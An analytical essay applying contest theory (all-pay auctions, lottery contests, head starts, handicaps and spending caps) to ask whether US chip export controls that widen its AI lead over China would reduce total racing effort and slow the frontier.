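# Widening a technology lead to slow an AI race

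## Why might a bigger lead mean less racing?

Contest theory is the branch of economics that studies competitions in which rivals spend resources they cannot recover to win a prize. Examples include lawsuits, promotion battles, research races and wars. Economists in the field commonly predict that unevenly matched rivals will spend less in total than evenly matched ones, and they call the drop the discouragement effect. Since 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the advanced chips that artificial intelligence (AI) runs on. If the discouragement effect applies to this rivalry, a government might reduce racing in AI by making the race more lopsided.

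Suppose two states are racing for a prize, such as the first AI system of some decisive kind, that is worth $100 billion to either of them. Each state's chance of winning equals its share of their combined progress, and a dollar buys the same progress in both. Each has spent $10 billion, so each has an even chance. If one spends another $10 billion, its chance rises from a half to two thirds. That gain is worth about $17 billion, more than the extra spending. The other state has the same incentive, so both keep spending.

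Now suppose that the second state loses access to good chips and must spend ten times as much for the same progress. If each side has spent $10 billion, the second state has about a 9% chance of winning. Another $10 billion would raise that to about 17%, a gain worth less than $8 billion, so this state, now the follower, stops spending more. The leader stops too, even though its own costs haven't changed. It already has a 91% chance, and another $10 billion would raise that only to 95%, a gain worth about $4 billion.

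Poor odds deter a state only because it can't recover what it spends, whether it wins or loses. If the loser got a refund, even a 9% chance would be worth a try. *Heterogeneity, Leveling the Playing Field, and Affirmative Action in Contests* (Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee, 2020) includes irretrievable spending in its definition of a contest and calls all such spending "effort". AI fits this definition loosely, because a data centre that a company builds for the race also serves paying customers, and the loser keeps it. Some of the two countries' spending would therefore continue even if the odds were hopeless. The prize doesn't have to go to one side, since according to the same survey the mathematics works equally well for a share of something divisible, such as a market.

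### Turning contest design around

Most economists who write about contests would treat the second half of the example as a problem to fix. Chowdhury and colleagues note that in the usual model, a designer sets the rules and wants as much total effort as possible, and so has a reason to make the contest more even. Golf handicaps strong players, and horse racing loads extra weight on favourites, to keep the competition exciting. *Discrimination in Contests*, by Mealem and Nitzan, lists the available tools. A designer can tax the favourite's prize and subsidise the outsider's, count one side's effort for more than the other's, give one side a head start, or change how strongly effort affects the odds of winning.

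Anyone who considers the effort wasteful or dangerous can use the same tools to reduce it, by handicapping the weaker competitor instead. Cutting off a rival's chips is one such tool. It works as a handicap if it makes each unit of progress more expensive for the rival, and as a cap on effort if the rival cannot get more chips at any price.

Economists have long seen reasons to want less effort in contests. Gordon Tullock argued in 1967 that what firms spend to obtain a tariff or a monopoly is a loss to society, on top of the damage done by the tariff or monopoly itself, because the spending produces nothing and only determines who gets the benefit. Anne Krueger named this behaviour rent-seeking in 1974. Tullock later wrote down the lottery contest, in which each side's chance of winning is its share of total effort. The two-state example above is a version of it. One of the standard models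 in contest theory therefore grew out of work that counted effort as a loss. Mealem and Nitzan list rent-seeking among the applications of contest theory but treat total effort as the designer's revenue. The two views are consistent, because effort that brings revenue to whoever runs the contest can still be a waste for society.

The AI case differs from lobbying in two ways. First, AI research produces useful things, so the main objection to the race is its danger, and effort is only a rough measure of danger. Second, no neutral party sets the rules, since a state that imposes chip controls is itself trying to win the race.

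### Spending, speed and danger

"Less racing" can mean that the contestants together spend less effort, that the world's most advanced system improves more slowly, or that the risk of catastrophe is lower. These often don't happen together, though people tend to talk as if they do.

If the follower gives up and the leader carries on as before, total effort falls, possibly by a lot, but the frontier advances at about the same speed because the leader was the one advancing it. The current race is somewhat like this. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese labs six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they could not follow so closely. Chinese labs learn from American models, buy training data after the price has dropped, and copy proven methods, which ChinaTalk calls "drafting", after cyclists who ride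 in another's slipstream. Some Chinese discoveries, especially about efficiency, flow back to American labs, but ChinaTalk judges that American innovations far outnumber them. If a follower like this dropped out, the race would use much less money and the frontier would slow only a little.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. The leader could therefore slow the frontier by itself, without anyone being discouraged from racing.

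The frontier can also slow without a drop in spending. A company that moved half its chips from building stronger models to testing its existing ones would slow down while spending the same amount. Danger can also fall without any change in speed. In one of ChinaTalk's two scenarios, American labs hold finished models back longer for safety tests, but capabilities keep growing at the same rate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how developers train their models, how well they can inspect them, and whether they will hold one back when something looks wrong. All of this takes effort, so a policy that cut safety work first would reduce total effort but increase the risk.

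### Chips as the lever

Compute is the usual word for the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI systems. It attracts policymakers because it is physical and comes from few suppliers. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, calls compute the most important ingredient of AI development. Talent, data and algorithms matter as well, on Anthropic's account, but a lab that is short of chips can do little with them, and it will also run fewer of the experiments that lead to better algorithms. (Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs whose supply it wants to restrict, which is a reason to read its estimates with some care.)

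Export controls are government rules on what companies may sell abroad. American controls cover the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making them. Compute denial is the broader aim of keeping a rival from buying, renting or making advanced compute, and export controls achieve it only partly. As Anthropic described them in May 2026, the rules covered the sale of chips but not their remote use, so a Chinese company could train a model on American chips in a data centre in Southeast Asia. Smugglers supply other chips. A follower can also get some of the results of compute it never had through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. Anthropic cites an estimate that, with tighter restrictions, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. That ratio does not mean that progress would cost a Chinese lab 11 times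 as much, because distillation and the other forms of drafting lower the cost.

### Giving up and slowing down

Two similar-sounding arguments for a wider lead rest on different claims. The discouragement argument, which the example illustrates, is that the follower sees its chances are poor and cuts its spending, and the leader then cuts its own because it has less to fear. The buffer argument is that a leader far enough in front can slow down without being overtaken, even if the follower keeps trying as hard as ever.

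In the buffer argument, the follower may spend more than before, as long as it stays slow. A chip shortage can keep it slow however it rates its chances. The leader must then choose to use the extra time, but doing so can undermine the other argument, that a large lead discourages the follower. If a leader that is 12 months ahead pauses for six months while the follower keeps moving, its lead shrinks to six months. The follower then has better odds and more reason to spend. Drafting reduces this effect, because a follower that learns from the leader's models slows down when new ones stop coming. But the leader is still using up the lead that was discouraging its rival.

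The buffer argument is the one that people in AI make. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made it in 2024 in *the free world must prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*. He thought that developers might have to delay by six months at a critical moment, or give a large share of their compute to safety research. A country with a two-year lead could "cash in" part of it to do this, while a two-month lead would leave no margin. He expected China to make "extraordinary efforts" to compete, rather than give up, once its leaders grasped what was at stake.

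*The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's January 2026 essay, argues that denying chips and chipmaking equipment to autocracies for a few years would give democracies a buffer they could use to build powerful AI more carefully. Amodei also writes that if the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would simply keep going, and that he cannot see how anyone would convince them otherwise. A footnote adds that China is determined to develop its own chip industry regardless. This comes close to denying the discouragement argument, because the follower he describes falls behind for lack of chips but keeps trying.

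In its paper on 2028, Anthropic calls for a lead of 12 to 24 months, mostly because of how it would affect who writes the rules for AI and who gains militarily. Its safety reason is similar to the buffer argument. Anthropic argues that in a neck-and-neck race, companies on both sides would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind, whereas a large lead would bring "breathing room". Anthropic also expects a lead to give Washington leverage over Beijing in talks on AI safety, and this leverage would not depend on either side slowing down first.

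The follower keeps competing in the paper's favourable scenario. China's chipmakers are years behind "despite increased state support", so its government is spending more on chips even in the scenario where the lead is widest. American labs are still releasing models with step-change advances in 2028, and their lead is growing. Judged by total effort or by the speed of the frontier, this is more racing. The scenario offers breathing room but doesn't show anyone using it to slow down.

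In early 2025, Amodei defended export controls as a way to keep democracies at the forefront and insisted that they were no way to "duck the competition". By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted the industry to slow its capability gains outright, and hoped for an extra year or two to make models safer without giving up the American lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his condition that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake, which is why his plan includes limits on chips, model theft and unauthorised distillation. The plan applies the buffer argument, since the size of the lead determines how much the leader can slow down without being overtaken.

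Others want the lead but make neither argument. President Trump opposes slowing down at all, and *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, urged democracies to build partnerships that would let them dominate the whole AI supply chain and set the pace together.

The closest thing to a discouragement argument appears in a critique, the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which attacks the hope of isolating adversaries until they are "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". The quotation is from Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where the bargain is to stop competing with the democracies in return for a share in the benefits of AI. The follower does give up because it cannot win, but the democracies also offer it those benefits and hold military superiority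 as the alternative, whereas the follower in a contest model drops out without compensation. Beijing's public response so far does not suggest that it is weighing such an offer. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported a hostile answer from China's commerce ministry when Amodei's September essay asked Washington to withhold chips and chipmaking equipment, though a ministry's rhetoric is weak evidence about what a state will spend.

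### What would have to be true

The discouragement argument thus has a respectable theory behind it and almost no declared supporters. Whether it works for AI turns on these questions:

- How large must the lead be? A tenfold handicap stops both states early in the example, but a small one might leave them spending almost as much as before.
- Does inequality reduce effort in every kind of contest, or only in simple ones with two rivals and a single prize?
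- Does a leader that is far ahead relax? American AI companies also race against one another, and a wider gap with China does nothing about that.
- How bad is it to lose? The loser in the example merely goes without $100 billion. A state that expects defeat to mean subjugation has reason to keep spending at very poor odds.
- Does a wider lead make a catastrophe less likely, given that a careless leader could cause one alone?
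- Can the follower set the leader back instead of catching up? The Cairo Review's essay warns that Beijing might move against Taiwan, where the most advanced AI chips come from, if it believed that American companies were close to human-level AI.
- Have the controls since 2022 widened the gap, and has China spent less on AI and chips as a result?

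## How much does a lead reduce effort in the standard models?

How much a lead reduces effort depends on how reliably the bigger spender wins. Economists mostly use two models, which differ sharply on this point. In an all-pay auction, the side with more progress always wins, however narrow the margin, and neither side recovers the effort it spent. In the lottery contest, which the two-state example used, more progress only improves the odds. A lead reduces total effort in both models, but the size of the reduction and the effect on the speed of the race differ a good deal, depending on how a government creates the lead.

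Below, the prize is worth V to each side, and V is 100 in the examples (say, billions of dollars). Each side chooses its spending without seeing the other's choice. A unit of progress costs one unit of money unless one side has an advantage.

### Why no fixed budget works

In an all-pay auction between two evenly matched states, if one settled on a budget of 60, the other could win for certain by spending 61. The first state would then rather spend 62, or nothing. A budget of 100 isn't stable either, because the rival would respond by spending nothing, and a budget of 1 would then have been enough to win. Every pair of fixed budgets gives at least one side a reason to change, so the game has no equilibrium in fixed budgets, or "pure strategies".

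The model has an equilibrium in which each side draws its budget at random from a range, with known odds, so neither can predict exactly what the other will spend. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy. Governments don't set budgets at random, but a rival that can't see into the budget process is in much the same position as if they did.

A side will randomise its budget only if every budget in its range does equally well, since otherwise it would pick the best one. This condition determines how likely each budget is. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the rival is equally likely to spend any amount between 0 and 100. Each extra unit of spending then adds one percentage point to the chance of winning, which is worth 1 and costs 1, so no budget in that range beats any other. Each side spends 50 on average, so together they spend the full value of the prize, and neither expects to gain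 anything.

Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, were the first to work out an equilibrium of this game. They argued that few lobbyists compete for political favours, and that they spend little compared with what the favours are worth, because unequal stakes keep out the contenders who value the prize least. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries then described all the equilibria in *The All-pay Auction with Complete Information* (1995), and found that there can be infinitely many with three or more contestants. With two contestants, there is only one equilibrium. Betto and Thomas (2023), in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers*, prove this for a broad class of these auctions, but not for those with head starts.

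### Why the follower expects to gain nothing

Now suppose that progress costs the follower 2 per unit and the leader 1. The follower will never buy more than 50 units, because 50 units would cost it the full value of the prize. The leader can therefore win for certain by buying slightly more than 50, which leaves it with a gain of 50. We can call the amount it pays the price of certain victory. The leader can always pay this price, so it must expect to gain at least 50.

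The follower has no such fallback, and on average it gains nothing. The two sides can't both have a real chance of picking the lowest amount of progress that either ever picks, because either would then spend slightly more to break the tie. So one of them is certain to lose when it picks that amount, and gains nothing. A side that randomises does equally well on average with every budget it uses, so this side gains nothing on average from any of them. The leader is sure of 50, so this side must be the follower.

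The leader can't expect a gain of more than 50 either. Spending 50 or more would gain it at most 50, so if it expected more than that, it would always spend less than 50. The follower could then beat the leader's largest budget for less than the prize is worth and make a profit, which the previous step ruled out.

One side always gets the prize, so the two sides' average effort and average net gains must add up to V. On average, the follower gains nothing, and the leader gains V minus the effort that would guarantee it victory. The two sides' combined effort therefore equals, on average, the effort that would guarantee the leader victory, even though the leader's own average effort is lower.

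*Head Starts in Contests* (Siegel 2011) gives a general version of this result. It defines a contestant's "reach" as the most progress it could make at a cost no greater than the value of the prize. With two contestants and one prize, the stronger contestant expects to gain the value of the prize minus its own cost of matching the weaker contestant's reach.

### Three kinds of advantage

The effort the leader would need to be sure of winning is therefore enough to determine total effort for any advantage.

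- If the leader has a head start of h, the follower can get as far as V, and the leader needs only V − h to match it. Total effort is V − h.
- If progress costs the leader c₁ per unit and the follower c₂, the follower can get as far as V/c₂, which would cost the leader V·c₁/c₂. Total effort is V·c₁/c₂.
- If the follower can't spend more than a cap of m, the leader can match it for m. Total effort is m.

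The first two results agree with Konrad's *Investment in the Absence of Property Rights* (2002), which solves a model with both advantages. In that model, an incumbent, such as a dictator or a manager, defends a position against a challenger. The result for the cap also requires that the leader win if both sides are exactly at the cap. Without this rule, the leader would spend slightly more than m, but the result would not change in substance. A cap on only one side is unusual. Kirkegaard's *Favoritism in Asymmetric Contests* (2009) describes the papers on caps as studying limits that apply to every contestant.

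With V = 100, total effort falls from 100 to 50 if the leader has a head start of 50, if the follower's cost is doubled, or if the follower's effort is capped at 50. The split of that 50 between leader and follower differs greatly among the three cases.

| Advantage | Leader spends | Follower spends | Follower's chance of winning | Advance of the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | V/2 = 50 | V/2 = 50 | 50% | 66.7 |
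| Head start h = 50 | (V − h)²/2V = 12.5 | (V² − h²)/2V = 37.5 | 37.5% | 20.8 |
| Follower's cost doubled | V·c₁/2c₂ = 25 | V·c₁/2c₂ = 25 | 25% | 29.2 |
| Follower capped at m = 50 | m − m²/2V = 37.5 | m²/2V = 12.5 | 12.5% | 39.6 |

All figures are averages. The last column gives the best progress either side achieves, measured from the best that existed at the start.

In all three cases the follower stays out of the race half the time, because the leader must do equally well with every budget it uses. That includes a budget close to zero, which can bring in an average of 50 only if the follower stays out half the time. The cases differ in what the follower does when it competes and in how much the leader spends to hold it off.

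When the leader has a head start, the follower must spend 50 units to draw level, so spending less than that is wasted. When the follower competes, it spends between 50 and 100, and its average is 37.5, including the times it spends nothing. The leader relies on its lead and spends nothing half the time. Otherwise it spends up to 50, for an average of 12.5. Siegel finds the same pattern in contests with several prizes, where contestants with bigger head starts win more often and spend less.

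**Handicap.** Any amount of progress can help the follower here, but each unit costs it 2. To keep the follower indifferent between budgets, the leader has to make each unit raise the follower's chance of winning by two percentage points, which is worth 2. The leader therefore chooses a level of progress between 0 and 50, with every level equally likely, and averages 25. When the follower competes, it spends between 0 and 100 and gets half as much progress as it spends, so its progress also averages 25.

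Below the cap, the follower pays the normal price, so each unit of progress must raise its chance of winning by only one percentage point. The leader therefore spreads half of its probability evenly over budgets between 0 and 50 and puts the other half on exactly 50, where it is sure to win. Its average budget is 37.5. The follower competes half the time, with an average budget of 25 when it does, so its overall average is 12.5.

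Total effort is the same under all three advantages, but they rank in opposite orders on two things a government might care about: the leader's chance of winning and how much the frontier slows. The cap gives the leader the highest chance of winning, 87.5%, but the frontier moves almost twice as fast as under the head start. The head start slows the frontier most, but it leaves the follower with a better than one-in-three chance of winning.

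### What chip controls resemble

Actual compute denial mixes all three. A head start is progress that already exists when the contest begins, and Siegel counts earlier investment and better technology among its sources. In AI, it would include the leader's existing models and working data centres. A one-off shock to the follower, such as a cancelled chip delivery or a one-year embargo, has the same effect, because the follower falls behind by a fixed amount and afterwards buys compute on the same terms as everyone else.

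Controls that leak are a handicap. The follower can pay smugglers a markup, rent chips through a third country, or use domestic chips that need more electricity and engineering for the same result. It can still get as much progress as it is willing to pay for. A cap requires much stricter controls. They have to stop both smuggling and renting, and the follower's own factories have to be running at full capacity, with no way to buy the machines that would expand them.

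The American rules were closer to a handicap than to a cap in May 2026 because they still left the rental route open. Closing it would make them more like a cap. In the model, replacing a doubled cost with a cap of 50 leaves total effort unchanged, halves the follower's spending and raises the leader's by half. A lower cap would also reduce total effort, but a cap that depends on factory output tends to rise as the follower builds more factories.

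Kirkegaard explains that a head start can't substitute for a handicap because a head start mainly affects whether the other side competes at all, while a handicap affects how the two sides compare once both are competing. In Konrad's model the two advantages reinforce each other. If the leader's unit cost is 1, total effort is V/c₂ − h, where V is the prize, c₂ is the follower's unit cost and h is the head start. With a prize of 100, doubling the follower's cost brings total effort to 50, and adding a head start of 25 brings it to 25. A head start alone must be worth 100 to bring effort to zero, but 50 is enough if the follower's cost is doubled. A handicap alone never brings effort to zero, and even if the follower's cost is ten times the leader's, the two sides still spend a total of 10.

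### When luck matters

The side that is slightly ahead might not win an AI race. Research is uncertain, and a lab with less compute may find the better idea. If the prize is a share of a market or of influence, the side that comes second still gets some of it. The lottery contest fits these cases better than a model in which the side slightly ahead always wins everything.

Let the leader make x₁ of progress and the follower x₂. The leader's chance of winning is x₁/(x₁ + x₂), and one more unit of progress raises it by x₂/(x₁ + x₂)². The leader keeps going until the value of that increase has fallen to the cost of the unit, and so does the follower:

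V·x₂/(x₁ + x₂)² = c₁

V·x₁/(x₁ + x₂)² = c₂

Adding the two lines gives V/(x₁ + x₂) = c₁ + c₂, so total progress is V/(c₁ + c₂). Substituting this into each line shows that both sides spend the same amount, V·c₁c₂/(c₁ + c₂)². Total effort is twice that, or 2V·c₁c₂/(c₁ + c₂)². Neither side needs to randomise, because a small change in spending changes the odds only slightly.

| Follower's cost relative to the leader's | Total effort, all-pay auction | Total effort, lottery contest |
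|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 |
| 1.2 | 83.3 | 49.6 |
| 2 | 50 | 44.4 |
| 4 | 25 | 32 |
| 10 | 10 | 16.5 |

The last row shows the tenfold handicap from the two-state example. With that handicap, each state would spend about 8 billion dollars, compared with 25 billion if they were evenly matched.

Evenly matched rivals spend half as much in the lottery contest as in the all-pay auction, because luck decides part of the outcome and each unit of effort does less to improve the chance of winning. A lead also reduces effort less in the lottery contest. Raising the follower's costs by a fifth cuts total effort by 17% in the all-pay auction but by less than 1% in the lottery contest, where even doubling them cuts it by only 11%. A small budget will probably win nothing in the auction, but it always gives the follower some chance in the lottery contest, so the follower never drops out. On average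 the follower still gains more than it spends, by 11 when its costs are double the leader's.

The two columns cross at a cost ratio of 1 + √2, or about 2.4. Beyond that point the lottery contest produces more effort than the auction. Mealem and Nitzan's *Contest effort* credits this result to a 2002 paper by Fang. It also reports that when rivals are uneven, some contest more decisive than pure luck but less decisive than the auction always produces more effort than the auction, so it is unsafe to treat the two columns as the extremes. Nobody can therefore read the size of the discouragement effect off this table without knowing how decisive a lead in AI would be. For modest leads, which are probably the relevant ones, the effect could be anything from negligible to large.

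Head starts work differently in a lottery contest, where the leader's head start counts as progress it has already made. An evenly matched side wants 25 units in total, so a leader with a head start of 10 adds only 15, while the follower still spends 25. Total effort falls to 40, and all of the fall comes from the leader. Yu (2026), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, cites the general point that head starts partly replace effort. Once the head start passes 25, the leader stops spending and the follower begins to cut back, but slowly. At a head start of 50, the follower still spends about 21. Total effort is then less than half of what a doubled cost would leave, mostly because the leader spends nothing.

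Capping the follower's spending at 50 has no effect in a lottery contest, because the follower would spend only 25 anyway. In the auction, the same cap matters because the follower sometimes needs to spend more than 50 to win. With a cap of 10 in the lottery contest, the follower spends 10 and the leader about 22, instead of 25 each. Most of the reduction in effort therefore comes directly from the limit on the follower.

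### If one side can watch the other

In the models so far, each side chooses its budget without seeing the other's. Konrad and Leininger (2005), in *The Generalized Stackelberg Equilibrium of the All-Pay Auction with Complete Information*, worked out what happens when some contestants must commit first and the others can see their choices.

If the follower commits first, the leader can match, at lower cost, any amount the follower could sensibly spend. The follower therefore spends nothing, and the leader wins the prize without spending anything either. Even the slightest cost advantage produces this result. If the leader commits first, it spends enough to guarantee victory, and the follower stays out. With the follower's costs doubled, total effort is 50, the same as when both choose simultaneously, but the leader does all the spending. Konrad and Leininger show that a leader who can choose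 when to commit would rather wait.

That discouragement effect is much stronger than any in the tables, and it takes very little to achieve. But it requires a follower that commits once, visibly and permanently, and a leader that can still match that commitment after seeing it. States in an arms race can usually spend more later, so neither side's first move settles much. Still, the result suggests that good intelligence about a rival's data centres could partly substitute for a larger lead.

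The calculations also assume that each side knows how much the prize is worth to the other. Without that knowledge, the discouragement effect is less reliable. In Kirkegaard's model of an auction with private valuations, a contestant that the rules favour may work harder. Seel and Wasser (2014) find that a head start can raise the highest individual effort even while lowering total effort.

### Slowing the follower or speeding up the leader

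A government can double the gap in costs in two ways. It can make progress twice as expensive for the follower, as compute denial tries to do, or half as expensive at home, with cheap electricity, faster permits for data centres or subsidies for chips. Total effort depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so the two sides spend 50 in the auction and 44.4 in the lottery contest either way. But lowering costs at home leads to more progress, because the same money buys more of it.

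| Unit costs (leader, follower) | Total progress, auction | Leader's share of it | Total progress, lottery | Leader's share of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 1 and 2 (slow the follower) | 37.5 | 25 | 33.3 | 22.2 |
| ½ and 1 (speed up the leader) | 75 | 50 | 66.7 | 44.4 |

Mealem and Nitzan's formulas give the same totals. In them, the contestants value the prize differently instead of having different costs, but a side with a unit cost of 2 and a prize of 100 behaves like one with a unit cost of 1 and a prize of 50. If v₁ and v₂ are the prize divided by each side's unit cost, total progress is v₂(v₁ + v₂)/(2v₁) in the auction and v₁v₂/(v₁ + v₂) in the lottery contest.

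In the auction, the leader's average progress is V/2c₂, which depends only on the follower's costs. The leader does half as much when the follower's costs double, because it needs less progress to hold off the follower. If the leader's own costs halve instead, it makes the same progress as before at half the cost. Subsidizing the leader therefore looks harmless, since total progress still falls from 100 to 75 as the follower gives up more often. But the leader's lack of response to its own costs is the least believable result in the model, because a company that sells what it builds has a reason to make more when building gets cheaper, whether or not a rival is close behind.

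In the lottery contest, the leader uses cheaper inputs to go faster. Total progress is V/(c₁ + c₂), so any fall in either side's costs raises it. If the rivals start with equal costs, halving the leader's costs raises total progress by a third and the leader's own progress by more than three quarters, even though total effort, measured by money spent, falls. Doubling the follower's costs instead slows the leader, but only by about a tenth.

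Drafting further weakens the case for subsidies. If Chinese labs learn from American models as ChinaTalk describes, making progress cheaper in America also makes it cheaper in China. Suppose the leader's unit cost falls from 1 to ½ and the follower gets half of that saving through imitation, so its unit cost falls to ¾. Total effort still drops, to 66.7 in the auction and 48 in the lottery contest, because the leader has an advantage. But total progress rises from 100 to 111 in the auction and from 50 to 80 in the lottery contest.

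## Does an unequal contest always mean less effort?

The all-pay auction and the lottery contest both predict that a lead will reduce total effort, and economists often treat this "discouragement effect" as a general rule. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020) dispute it in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, published in the *Review of Economic Design* in 2025. They conclude that the effect has no robust theoretical foundation in contests fought only once. They also criticize surveys of the field, including those by Chowdhury and colleagues and by Mealem and Nitzan, for treating the contrary results they report mainly as aberrations.

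In the usual story, the follower cuts its effort first and the leader then does the same, but neither step is guaranteed.

### A contest in which a lead raises effort

Drugov and Ryvkin's main example is a tournament of the kind that Lazear and Rosen introduced in 1981 to study pay. Each side's result is its effort plus some luck, and the better result wins a prize worth 1. A side that makes e units of effort lowers its payoff by ½e², so each extra unit lowers it by more than the last. An advantage of τ multiplies the leader's effort, e₁, by τ and divides the follower's, e₂, by τ. The difference between the two sides' luck is equally likely to fall anywhere between −½ and ½, so the leader's chance of winning is ½ + τe₁ − e₂/τ.

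Another unit of effort raises the leader's chance of winning by τ but lowers its payoff by e₁, so the leader stops at e₁ = τ. The same reasoning gives e₂ = 1/τ for the follower. Total effort is τ + 1/τ, which is 2 when the sides are equal (τ = 1) and 2.5 when τ = 2.

Those numbers can't be taken literally, because at τ = 2 the formula gives the leader a 425% chance of winning. Giving luck a wider range, from −1.5 to 1.5, fixes this and keeps the result. Every effort is then a third as large, and total effort still rises by 25%, from 0.67 to 0.83. The leader's effort doubles, the follower's halves, and the leader wins about 92% of the time. Spending rises much more, from 11% of the prize's value to 24%, because the leader's extra units of effort cost more than its earlier ones.

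In most contests, extra effort is most likely to change the result when the race is close. In this example luck is spread evenly, so a unit of effort shifts the odds as much in a lopsided race as in a close one. The lopsided race therefore doesn't discourage effort in the usual way, and the leader responds only to having become more productive.

Chip controls, however, don't make the leader more productive. If the follower's productivity halves and the leader's stays the same, the leader's effort stays at 0.33, the follower's falls from 0.33 to 0.17, and total effort falls from 0.67 to 0.5. The example was built to show that inequality can encourage effort, but all of the increase in it comes from the boost to the leader.

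### Two ways of being stronger

Drugov and Ryvkin call whatever makes a contestant strong or weak its "type", and they sort models by whether types are relative or absolute. Types are relative if two equal rivals make the same effort however strong they both are, so only their relative strength matters. Types are absolute if two strong rivals make a different amount of effort from two weak ones.

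In the lottery contest, types are relative if effort means money spent, but absolute if it means progress made. With a prize of 100, two equal rivals spend 25 each whatever progress costs. If progress becomes half as expensive for both, they still spend 25 each but make twice as much progress.

With relative types, it makes sense to ask whether inequality raises or lowers effort, and the answer depends on the model. With absolute types, Drugov and Ryvkin prove that total effort depends on a kind of average of the two sides' strengths. In the lottery contest, this average is the harmonic mean, which depends heavily on the weaker side. So whether more inequality means more progress depends on how much strength the leader gains for each unit the follower loses.

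Suppose both sides start with a productivity of 1, meaning one unit of progress per unit of money, and together make 50 units of progress. If the leader's productivity rises to 1.25 and the follower's falls to 0.75, total progress falls to 46.9. If the leader's rises to 3 instead, with the follower's still at 0.75, total progress rises to 60, even though the two sides' combined spending falls from 50 to 32. A government that denied its rival chips while subsidising its own data centres could similarly increase total progress even as total spending fell.

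Taking away progress the follower has already made can also backfire by raising total effort. Suppose each side in a lottery contest starts with 10 units of progress and wants 25 in all. Each adds 15, so total effort is 30. If the follower loses its 10 units, it adds 25 while the leader still adds 15, so total effort rises to 40 even though the contest has become less equal. In the all-pay auction, where only the difference between the two sides counts, the same loss lowers total effort from 100 to 90.

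### What survives of the discouragement effect

According to Drugov and Ryvkin, the only widely used model that follows the usual story exactly is the lottery contest, together with a close variant in which an advantage adds to a side's result and the two sides' luck is most likely to be about equal. In both versions, the two sides cut their effort by the same amount. In another of their examples, total effort falls only because the follower cuts more than the leader adds. They also show that in models with relative types, when the sides are nearly equal, the changes in the two sides' effort cancel out or are both close to zero. A small lead therefore hardly changes total effort in these models, whichever direction a large lead would push it.

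Drugov and Ryvkin's main analysis covers two-sided contests with an equilibrium in fixed budgets. This excludes the all-pay auction, so their critique does not apply to the auction's large discouragement effect. They also allow that a model that predicts discouragement may be closest to reality. The evidence they cite from sport is mixed. Golfers and chess players do worse when a superstar is competing, while sprinters and swimmers do better.

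The critique therefore weakens the general rule more than it weakens the case for compute denial. Making new progress more expensive for the follower reduces total effort in both standard models and in the tournament above. But the critique means we can't assume that every policy that widens the gap will do the same.

### When the leader's work helps the follower

In all these models, the leader's research doesn't change the follower's productivity, but in AI it often does. Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, study a contest where extra effort by the leader can make the follower's effort less productive, which they call suppression, or more productive, which they call empowerment. Their example is a patent race. With strong patents, a leading firm's research closes off the best line of work to its rival. If patents are weak, the knowledge spreads through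 imitation, reverse engineering and staff who change jobs, so the rival's own research achieves more.

If the two sides invest x and y, the first side's chance of winning is

½ + (x − y)(c − b(x + y) + axy).

Here c is the return on the first bit of effort, b determines how fast returns diminish, and a is the feedback between the two sides, which is positive for suppression and negative for empowerment. The lottery contest's formula always produces suppression, whatever the rivals are like, and the all-pay auction is the extreme case of suppression. Both standard models therefore assume that a leader never helps its follower.

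Sorokin and Matros give both sides the same costs, so their results don't show the effect of a handicap. The table gives new solutions to their equations for a follower whose costs are 50% higher than the leader's, with b = c = 1 and a leader's unit cost of ½. It shows spending as a percentage of the prize.

| Feedback | Total effort, equal costs | Total effort, handicapped follower | Change in the leader's progress |
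|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression (a = 1) | 29.3 | 22.8 | −6% |
| None (a = 0) | 25.0 | 21.9 | 0 |
| Empowerment (a = −1) | 22.5 | 20.7 | +2% |

The handicap reduces total effort in every row, by 22% under suppression but only 8% under empowerment. The leader slows down only under suppression. Under empowerment it speeds up slightly, because its effort achieves more when the follower does less.

Published research is the clearest case of empowerment in AI. When a leading lab describes a better training method, a rival that adopts it gets more from every chip it buys. Copying a model through distillation works similarly if a better model to copy makes the follower's own training more productive. Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, is harder to classify. A follower that builds on the weights may get more from its own spending, but one that only uses the model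 gets free progress and may spend less. Suppression is also possible, for instance if the leader buys scarce chips or draws away the best researchers with high salaries. The drafting that ChinaTalk described suggests that empowerment has been important, which would make the discouragement effect weaker than the standard models predict.

A government could try to strengthen the effect by keeping research secret and guarding models more closely, but moderate suppression also makes a lead more worth fighting for. In the table, effort between evenly matched rivals is 22.5 under empowerment and 29.3 under suppression. With the handicap, effort under suppression is 22.8, still slightly above the 22.5 for an open race between equals. The figures depend on the parameters, but Sorokin and Matros find that effort generally rises with suppression up to a point and then falls. Secrecy could therefore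 make a lead more discouraging and still leave effort higher than it would be without secrecy.

### When the race has several rounds

In an AI race, labs train a model, see how it compares with their rivals' models, and then decide how much to spend on the next one. A follower that can overtake the leader may keep going despite a much larger gap than it would accept in a contest with only one round, while a follower that can't may give up over a much smaller gap.

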